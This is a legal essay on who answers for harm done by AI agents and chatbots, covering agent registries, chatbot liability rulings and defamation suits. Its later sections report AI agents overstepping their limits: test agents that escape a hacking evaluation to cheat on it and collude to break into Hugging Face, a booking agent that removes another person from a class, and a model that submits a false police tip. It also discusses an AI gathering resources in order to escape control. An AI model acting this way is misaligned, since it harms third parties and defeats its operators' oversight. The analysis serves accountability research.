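He and colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026, after internal testing. No launch announcement was easy to find by early December, though the system may have opened quietly. They had promised to publish figures after the launch, including the number of traces, but to give some only as rough ranges because they are government data. They also committed in advance not to treat zero traces as proof that the system deters misuse, since it could just as well mean that few people had joined.

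The system is easy to confuse with GB/Z 185-2026, a set of standards that China's standards administration presented on 26 June 2026. The standards describe how agents from different makers should identify, find and communicate with one another. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), agents authenticate each other before they interact. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* reports that a state electronics standards institute led the drafting with more than thirty organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. It counts eight documents, while *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists seven by number.

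One of the seven defines an identity code for agents. All seven are only guidance for now, so using the code is voluntary. But SESEC reports that the administration plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after pilot users have tested them, and warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code. A victim would still need to know whether the body that issued the code had checked who was behind the agent.

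A third document, the *Implementation Opinions* of 8 May 2026, has caused more confusion because reports differ on whether it plans a national registration platform for agents or only research into one. Three government bodies issued it to promote agents and to deal with risks such as leaks of private data and actions that users never authorised, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026). City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported that the authorities "plan to build a national registration platform" to give agents digital IDs. However, the newsletter Geopolitechs mentions only research into such platforms, and China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes the platform as under exploration.

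The official wording on a related point favours the cautious reading. City News Service reported that sectors such as healthcare "will face mandatory standards". In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, the Opinions direct officials to "support the formulation of mandatory standards" in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so someone still has to write them. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also calls the document guidelines. Someone running an agent in China therefore has reason to treat the Opinions as a sign of where policy is going and to watch for the mandatory version of the identity code.

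### Registering the provider

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity suggested a bargain in which agents identify themselves and large stores cannot turn them away without a good reason. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill along these lines, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, users could choose an AI agent to act for them on large platforms, which would have to admit it on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and certify that it meets certain duties. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these duties and seek penalties, possibly for each user affected.

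Warner's earlier draft, published on 29 June, applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). That threshold would cover Amazon but not a neighbourhood forum. The draft required agents to record their actions as they happened and make the record available to the user. It also barred them from passing their authority to another agent without the user's express permission, which would help when a chain of agents makes it hard to see who did what.

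The bill would give the user a named provider and a record of what the agent did, but it would not settle who pays when something goes wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and is booked into a far more expensive room than expected. The user can say that no sensible assistant would have booked it, the provider can say that the request was vague, and the hotel can say that it accepted a valid booking from a registered agent. The bill also doesn't determine when an agent's booking legally binds its user, who would still need to win under existing law.

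One provision could even make that harder. If a recognised body has certified an agent, the law would presume that the provider complied with its duties unless someone proved otherwise. This is a reasonable reward for submitting to inspection, but the certifier examines the agent before the booking goes wrong. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent did what it did, and without one an injured customer will struggle to rebut the presumption.

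Goodman also worries about the FTC as registrar. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to political pressure. Removing a provider from the register could cut off all its customers' agents at once. SIC's off switch affects only one person's agents at a time, though nobody outside government seems to have a say in its use.

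The bill also does not deal with agents that act as if they were the user. It assumes that registered agents will enter a platform through a separate interface, but an agent like Comet controls the customer's own browser. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a provider that lost its registration might be able to go back to working through the browser. The bill also assumes that consumers get their agents from a supplier. MJ Rathbun's operator set up free software at home, and it is hard to say who the provider would have been. The bill was still pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it.

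### Registering a company that agents run

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI agents run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Arbel and colleagues would require it to disclose its human owners when it is formed, and a change of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. Many US states, by contrast, let people set up a limited liability company without naming its owners.

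Each A-corp would have a number and a secret master key, which the owner would give to an AI agent acting as manager. The manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. In the story of the slow internet connection, one copy of the assistant might get permission to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might get permission to spend up to $100. A public register would hold the matching public keys and the limits on each agent's authority, so a seller could check a token within a fraction of a second and refuse a purchase over the limit.

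The law would treat anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. The company could not blame a rogue agent or argue that the manager never meant to give the agent so much power. This would close the gap the shopkeeper faced at the start, when she could not hold an operator liable for an AI's wrong the way she could hold an employer liable for an employee's. She would still have to show that the company had committed a wrong, and a court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a company with no human managers.

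Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing money to make these companies behave consistently. Every agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue its goal. The manager will therefore share its powers carefully, because a helper with different aims could spend the company's money on them or expose it to a damages claim. In their example, two copies of one model are told to book flights, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it might let the other only look up taxi prices to the airport. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and disappear, so over time most of the remaining companies should be ones whose agents work toward the same goals.

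Letting badly run A-corps fail may be a good way to sort agents, but it would leave their victims unable to collect damages. An A-corp that collapses because a helper misused its money has nothing left to pay them with.

Limited liability makes the problem worse. Suppose an owner puts $2,000 into an A-corp that runs Marla Quill, and the false post costs the shopkeeper $40,000. She can collect the $2,000, or whatever remains of it, but needs a legal ground to recover the rest from the owner. Arbel and colleagues reply that existing law provides several. Courts can hold owners personally liable if the owners underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners are also liable for harm they ordered and for carelessness in creating the AI system. Laws against moving assets out of creditors' reach should help if the owner empties the company's account after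 a complaint arrives.

They also argue that a limit on liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making humans pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. The second point holds for deterrence but leaves out compensation. A careful owner may have been unable to prevent the post, but still chose to run the agent, and the shopkeeper had no part in that choice. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed.

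They don't expect people to adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. Businesses can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but some prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to refuse. The law would therefore eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp, and require businesses and platforms to check that they do. A platform that failed to check might share liability for the harm. This shared liability could be the most valuable part of the plan for the shopkeeper, because the forum is much more likely than the A-corp to have money.

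It is less certain whether she could look up the owners herself. Arbel and colleagues describe A-corps as publicly tying what an AI does to known humans, which would let her find the owners in minutes. But they also compare the credential to a credit card, where the shop sees a valid card and only the bank knows the customer unless legal process forces it to tell. In that case she would need a court order, as she does now.

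One objection to the plan is that an AI might behave well until it has enough resources to stop obeying anyone, and that an A-corp would help it gather them. Arbel and colleagues respond that the AI would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. An agent that can earn money lawfully has less to gain from breaking the law, and other A-corps that profit from stable rules would have reason to help stop it. This response is convincing for an agent only slightly ahead of its rivals, but much weaker for one that waits until nobody can confiscate anything, which is the case the objection is about.

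Others fear that A-corps would slowly take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone anyway, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and voters can restrict them. But to tax A-corps that owned most of the economy, governments would have to stay independent of them, and Arbel and colleagues give little reason to believe that governments would.

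### What each register would give a victim

| | China's identity layer | AI AGENT Act | Algorithmic corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | The person or organisation running the agent | The company supplying the agent | A company that agents run, and its human owners |
| Who has to join | Nobody by law, but services can insist | Providers that want access to large platforms | Eventually, anyone whose agent deals with the public |
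| What a victim can learn | The registered person's name, if an authority runs a trace | The provider's name | The company, and its owners either directly or by court order |
| Source of compensation | Whatever that person owes and can pay under ordinary law | Whatever the provider or user owes under ordinary law | The company's assets, and in some cases the owners' |
| Stage in 2026 | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter | Pending in committee when last reported | Academic proposal |

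The best register for a victim depends on what she is missing. The buyer of the wrong phone batteries already knows whose agent she used, and in a register of persons she would find only her own name. Warner's bill would give her a detailed record and a provider with something to lose. The shopkeeper is a stranger to Marla Quill, and the bill's duties mainly protect the agent's user, so a provider could follow all the user's instructions and still leave the shopkeeper with a ruined reputation. She needs the Chinese system's link to a person or the A-corp's link to an owner.

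Neither link guarantees that she will be compensated. A paid stand-in can own an A-corp as easily as pass a face check, and a genuine owner may have no savings. Registered car owners often couldn't pay for the damage they cause either, so most governments require drivers to carry insurance. Any of the three registers could add a similar requirement. Insurers would then have their own reasons to ask who runs an agent and how closely anyone is watching it.

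## Air Canada and Google: when a company answers for its chatbot's words

Registers of agents are meant to identify who is behind a persona, but a chatbot on a company's own website is already tied to that company. A customer who gets a wrong answer from it knows whom to sue without a canary or face check. The dispute is over whether the company owes her anything for text that none of its staff wrote.

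### A refund that the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. According to its answer, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after the journey.

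Moffatt bought separate tickets for the outbound and return flights, applied for the refund within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He replied that a chatbot is just part of the website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information there. People often retell the case as if the airline itself had called the chatbot a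 separate legal person.

The airline's actual argument is the odder of the two, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers on the job. Treating the chatbot as a servant should therefore have made Air Canada's position worse.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. On reliance, Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe.

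His finding of carelessness is the least supported part of the decision. He did not discuss how often the chatbot made mistakes or how a careful airline would have tested it, and Air Canada had told him nothing about the chatbot. In practice, a wrong answer that the airline did not explain was enough to establish carelessness. An airline that presented test records and evidence that it corrected errors promptly might have done better.

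Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because the airline did not produce them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. He made two mistakes in adding up the fares and taxes, and by his own figures the award should have been C$20 higher.

The decision is famous but has very little authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision. Neither side had a lawyer. Five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, in a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Judges elsewhere may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

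### Google's summaries and the two publishers

Moffatt was a customer who believed the chatbot. In the leading German case, a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary sued over false statements about them that other people had read.

In January 2026, when anyone typed the publishing house's name into Google's German search page, Google automatically suggested adding the word for "scam". The resulting search brought up an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI that appears above the usual links. One overview began with "yes" and described the firm as known for dubious business practices. The overviews mentioned subscription traps, frequent name changes, and bills for services supposedly ordered in phone calls that never took place, and they advised customers on what to do. They also connected the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning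 about one of those companies, and it did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim order forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case drew international attention in June.

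The publishers sought an order to stop the statements and did not ask for damages. Under German law, a claimant can get such an order against whoever caused the disturbance without proving fault. But German courts distinguish between a party that makes a statement and one that merely helps people find it. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only when someone points out a specific and obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without search engines and they cannot vet every page. Google argued that the same rule covered its summaries.

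The Munich judges disagreed, for several reasons:

- The overviews summarised and evaluated the search results in new words and under headings that none of the linked pages used.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, above all the connection with the other companies.
- Google introduced the AI, and only Google can influence its algorithms.
- Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it, without having to contact the people who wrote those pages.
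- People can use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries.

On this view the summaries were Google's own statements, and the legal protection for search engines and hosting services did not apply.

Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The judges applied an old rule that a newspaper publisher can be liable for a false front page even if the article inside corrects it, since many people read only the front page. The overview likewise made sense by itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. They added that a summary would be far less useful if readers had to check every link before believing it, so this defence weakened Google's case for the feature.

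The judges' best argument was that the publishers had nobody else to sue. The law firm had written nothing about the publishers, and neither had anyone else whose page Google's AI had used to connect them with the other companies, so only Google could have made the statement. The court considered requiring Google to check a summary only after a complaint, but Google would have lost under that rule too, because it had received two complaints and had not compared the summary with its sources.

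Google's freedom of expression carried little weight. Some of the offending text was opinion, which German law protects strongly, but an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction.

### A Berlin court sees a search result

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of the same product. A perfume company complained that Google's AI summaries named its brands and listed cheaper imitations with links to the sellers. The Berlin judges held that a reasonably attentive user recognises the summaries as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write its own content. They also held that Google does not steer the summaries' content, since that depends on what others have published. The Munich judges had treated Google's control of the algorithms as a reason to hold it responsible.

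The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the rulings need not conflict (*KI Flash*, 2026). The perfume summaries largely repeated the linked pages, while the scam summaries included invented connections. The legal tests also differed. The trademark test is whether Google used the brand names to promote its own business, and a summary can be Google's statement without being an advertisement for Google.

That reconciles the two courts' results better than their reasoning, because the courts disagree about how an ordinary user reads an AI summary. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works, and warns that treating every output as the provider's own could push companies to suppress too much. It also suggests that Munich's duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than who counts as the author. The duty probably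 matters more to victims too, since they mostly want somebody to read the complaint and fix the text, and under the Munich ruling Google cannot wait until the error is obvious.

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false* (2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* says that Google did not explain how to tell these errors from the feature's normal operation, and that it is likely to cite the Berlin ruling. No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December.

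### Grok, a persona with its own account

Unlike AI Overviews, xAI's chatbot Grok has a name and a character, and it answers users publicly from its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025, the account replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which was listed as receiving a "high share" of federal money. Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

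On 23 September, LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim. In only a few sentences on the AI, the judges found that xAI had made the posts its own by presenting them on the account it runs. They did not accept that users discount a post because an AI wrote it. They reasoned that users would, if anything, give Grok's statements extra weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

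The order shows how little a claimant has to prove when the company behind a persona is known and she only wants a statement stopped. But it is a weak precedent because the court issued it without a hearing and xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true. It was also provisional; as heise online explained at the time, xAI could still contest it and the main proceedings were pending.

Suppose Marla Quill had posted her accusation in Germany and the shopkeeper had found the man who runs the account. A court that followed the Hamburg ruling could order him to take the accusation down whether or not he had read it. But to recover her lost sales, the shopkeeper would have to show that he acted deliberately or carelessly, because German law generally requires fault for damages.

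### Why American claimants find it harder

The difference between an order to stop and an award of money explains much of the contrast with the United States. American claimants mostly sue for damages, which requires them to prove fault, and American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before a trial.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false claim that he had been accused of embezzlement. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reported that a Georgia judge had refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. Sixteen months later, the same judge ruled for OpenAI. Walters had argued, in essence, that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge held that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company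 in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

This is nearly the reverse of Rivers's approach to Air Canada, where the wrong answer itself was most of the evidence of carelessness.

A claimant can get closer to proving fault by complaining first. The best example so far is the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, and the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his account. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was producing falsehoods about him, and tagged the company and its chief executive. An employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He wrote again in the summer of 2025, and Google's legal department received letters dated 31 July and 12 August. The 22 outputs he is suing over all came after that. They included false claims that he had committed sexual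 assault, had a criminal record and abused an ex-wife who does not exist.

In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. She called it "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026), but she decided the motion on familiar principles and did not settle the new questions. In Delaware, a judge deciding such a motion must assume that the claimant's version of the facts is true and let the claim proceed if success is reasonably conceivable. Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show publication, actual malice or damage, but it accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

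If Starbuck is a public figure, he will eventually have to prove actual malice, which depends on what Google knew or suspected. His complaints to Google should help, but Google can reply that being told about one false statement doesn't mean it knew the next one would be false. Unlike a newspaper that reprints an accusation after a correction, a chatbot may produce a new accusation every day without anyone at Google seeing it. How courts treat general knowledge that a chatbot makes false statements could decide many of these suits.

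The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is much more like the shopkeeper's. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, though no government had ever sued it. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, where judges have a reputation for dismissing fewer suits, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes. Unlike Walters, who conceded that he had lost nothing, Wolf River can show a jury the contracts it lost.

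| Case | What the claimant wants | Does the claimant have to prove fault? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A refund | Yes, carelessness | C$812.02 |
| Hamburg, Grok | An order to stop | No | Interim order |
| Munich, AI Overviews | An order to stop | No | Interim order; Google said it would appeal |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Damages | Yes | OpenAI won |
| Starbuck v. Google | Damages | Yes, and actual malice if he is a public figure | Not dismissed |
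| Wolf River v. Google | Damages | Yes, though carelessness may be enough | Stayed out of federal court |

### California's ban on blaming the AI

None of the American defendants above won by arguing that the AI had acted by itself, and California now bars that argument. Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants, who include the model provider, the fine-tuner and the operator, may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

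The statute still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies, and it does not create strict liability. If Marla Quill's operator lived in California, the shopkeeper would still have to prove every element of defamation, including fault. The operator could reply that the shop's sales had fallen because a competitor opened next door, that nobody could have foreseen a local news persona accusing anyone of a crime, or that the model provider should bear part of the blame.

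The second of those replies comes close to the one the statute forbids. A defendant may not argue "the agent decided to write this, so I am not responsible", but may argue "no careful person would have expected the agent to write this", which is an argument about foreseeability. Defence lawyers will presumably choose the permitted wording. A judge will have to determine whether the defendant is talking about his own precautions or only about the machine's independence.

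AB 316 would have ruled out Air Canada's argument, but it would have made little difference to Walters, who lost for lack of evidence about OpenAI's conduct. DeMott's account of agency law, in which an electronic agent is no different from a fax machine, already supported the same conclusion. The statute's main practical benefit is that a claimant no longer has to pay a lawyer to win that argument. Its provision on comparative fault could cost her more, because she may need records from each company the operator blames.

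### Name, profit and the chance to check

The simplest reason to hold a company responsible for a bot is that the bot carries the company's name. This reasoning worked against Air Canada and xAI, and it means customers don't have to learn how a company built its website. Nobody in *Moffatt* asked whether Air Canada had bought its chatbot from a supplier. If it had, it could have tried to recover the C$812.02 under its contract with that supplier, without involving the passenger.

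But a name identifies the responsible company only if the company is actually behind the bot. A fraudster can put an airline's logo on a fake support bot, and the bot's words are then not the airline's. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, the seller similarly learned that a company email address did not prove its user could act for the company. The name MJ Rathbun did not lead to anyone. Even a genuine name may not settle whose words a reader is reading, as the Berlin ruling shows. It settles even less when a user invents the persona and a platform hosts it, as on Character.AI.

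Profit is a weaker reason for holding a company liable than it seems. Neither Rivers nor the Hamburg judges relied on it. The Berlin judges, following earlier European rulings on search advertising, held that advertisements beside the summaries did not make Google responsible for the brand names in them. In *Batzel v. Smith*, a sponsor was not liable for what a website published merely because the sponsor hoped to benefit from the site. The Munich judges mentioned Google's commercial interest only when weighing its freedom of expression. A rule based on profit would also not cover a hobbyist who runs an agent as an experiment and earns nothing from it.

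The company's ability to check the text is the best of the three reasons, because it connects responsibility to something the company could have done. Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own refund rules, and Google had the pages its summaries drew on. Both companies could check the text far more easily than its readers could, and could correct an error for all of them at once.

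This reason is weaker when the company has nothing to check the text against. A model provider has no document showing whether a particular shopkeeper sells stolen phones, and even a human editor would have to make enquiries. A complaint narrows the task because it identifies the person and the accusation. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so deleting one answer does not prevent a similar one later. In the Munich case, the offending overviews had disappeared before judgment, but the judges still saw a risk that they would return. To comply, a company has to block the accusation however it is worded, and a crude filter could also block true reports about the same person.

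*Moffatt* also depended on a customer relationship that many victims do not have. The airline owed its customer a duty of care over what it told them, but the shopkeeper is not Marla Quill's customer and never relied on the post. The shopkeeper has to use defamation law, where an operator who checks nothing may be harder to treat as the publisher. All of these cases are about words, which somebody reads and attributes to a speaker. When an agent breaks into a computer, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, there is no reader's impression to help a court decide who is responsible, and the operator's precautions matter much more.

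## The Hugging Face intrusion: a known operator and an act nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. The company's staff could reconstruct much of what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, but they did not know which model was running the agents, and they named no attacker.

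Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could hack with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents had gone outside the test to look for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the agents and launched the test, so it was the model provider, the operator and the principal. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

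### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to odd behaviour in one of their own test runs, but they did not connect it with the news of the intrusion. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

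Each company had half of the evidence. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI through the server name, but an operator that wanted to stay hidden would not have phoned the victim. A log search of the kind Chocron and colleagues propose could have saved some of those days if it covered a company's internal tests as well as its customers.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent a small team to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Working out which of the 700 did what would be an enormous job, but Hugging Face didn't need to do it to find the responsible party, because they all had the same principal. This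 is what Arbel and colleagues mean by thin identity.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI noticed the problem before Hugging Face told it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July started the inquiry. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) is consistent with both accounts, reporting that OpenAI was already investigating but did not see the link until it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. The difference matters for a negligence claim because detecting the problem itself would show that OpenAI was at least monitoring its agents.

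### A gym class in Australia and a murder tip in Philadelphia

Two much smaller incidents from the same summer raise the same legal problem. In Australia, a man called Andrew asked an agent running on OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun, to book his gym classes. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent told him it had found a way to book several weeks ahead, well past the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed the person in first place to test what the booking system would allow.

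Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports the request differently, in a way that would matter to a lawyer. In its account, Andrew asked the agent to move him up, not whether it could. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The story seems to rest largely on what the agent reported to Andrew, so it is best treated as an allegation.

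The operator in the Philadelphia case was also an AI company. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached a detective.

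The police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later, on 7 October (the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident, which they put at two months, "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

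Attributing the false tip depended entirely on the operator's honesty, because a false tip from a model looks like one from anybody else and no one in Philadelphia was searching for its author.

### The missing state of mind

A claimant in any of these cases can name an operator. She still has to show that the operator did something the law forbids, and the laws that seem to fit best require intent or knowledge.

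The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon relied on against Perplexity, covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code requires that the person intended to cause the access or change and knew it was unauthorised. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. Claude did almost exactly that, but Claude is not a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the form.

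OpenAI's staff did intend their agents to hack the targets in the test, but that intent doesn't carry over to the intrusion. Under tort law's doctrine of transferred intent, a man who swings at one person and hits another is liable to the one he hit. The doctrine requires a wrongful intent, and attacking a target that you set up yourself wrongs nobody.

Looking for the intent in the agents doesn't help either, because vicarious liability requires someone the law can treat as a wrongdoer. If 700 human contractors had broken into Hugging Face while doing a job for OpenAI, the company's lawyers would have had to argue about whether the break-in was within the scope of that job. Because the intruders were AI agents, the lawyers can start by arguing that there was no wrongdoer at all.

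A claimant can try to prove that the operator knew enough to be liable. California's computer crime statute covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission, so the defendant need not have accessed it personally. Courts also treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

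Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, took this route when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI knew beforehand that hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

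OpenAI's own report contains much that LASST can use. In late May an internal team noticed that some agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the same kind of hacking test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found much more serious interference with an internal system. They took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the public internet again the next day.

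That record supports a charge of carelessness better than one of willful blindness. People who follow up an alert, shut a system down and repair it are not avoiding the facts, even if they draw the wrong conclusion from them. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. To show willful blindness, LASST would need evidence that somebody thought an outside break-in was highly likely and chose not to check. Internal messages might contain such evidence, but nothing published so far does. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy stops OpenAI from pleading that the agents acted alone, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

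### Suing over the test instead of the break-in

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". On this theory, the wrongful act is the decision to run the test, which people at OpenAI made on purpose. The main argument therefore doesn't depend on whether anybody wanted the agents to reach Hugging Face.

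Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, had urged investigators to do roughly this two weeks earlier. They warned that investigators who focused on how the models behaved, rather than on what managers decided, could end up building the company's defence for it. This is good advice for a claimant, because a court can ask an engineer why the tests resumed on 7 July but can't cross-examine a model about its motives.

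California still has much to prove under this theory. Nuisance law developed around problems such as smoke, blocked roads and polluted water, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with any right of the general public. Bonta answers in part by pointing to other cases. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

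An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This could help OpenAI's defence, because courts consider industry custom when deciding what reasonable care requires. But if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable. American judges have also held since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

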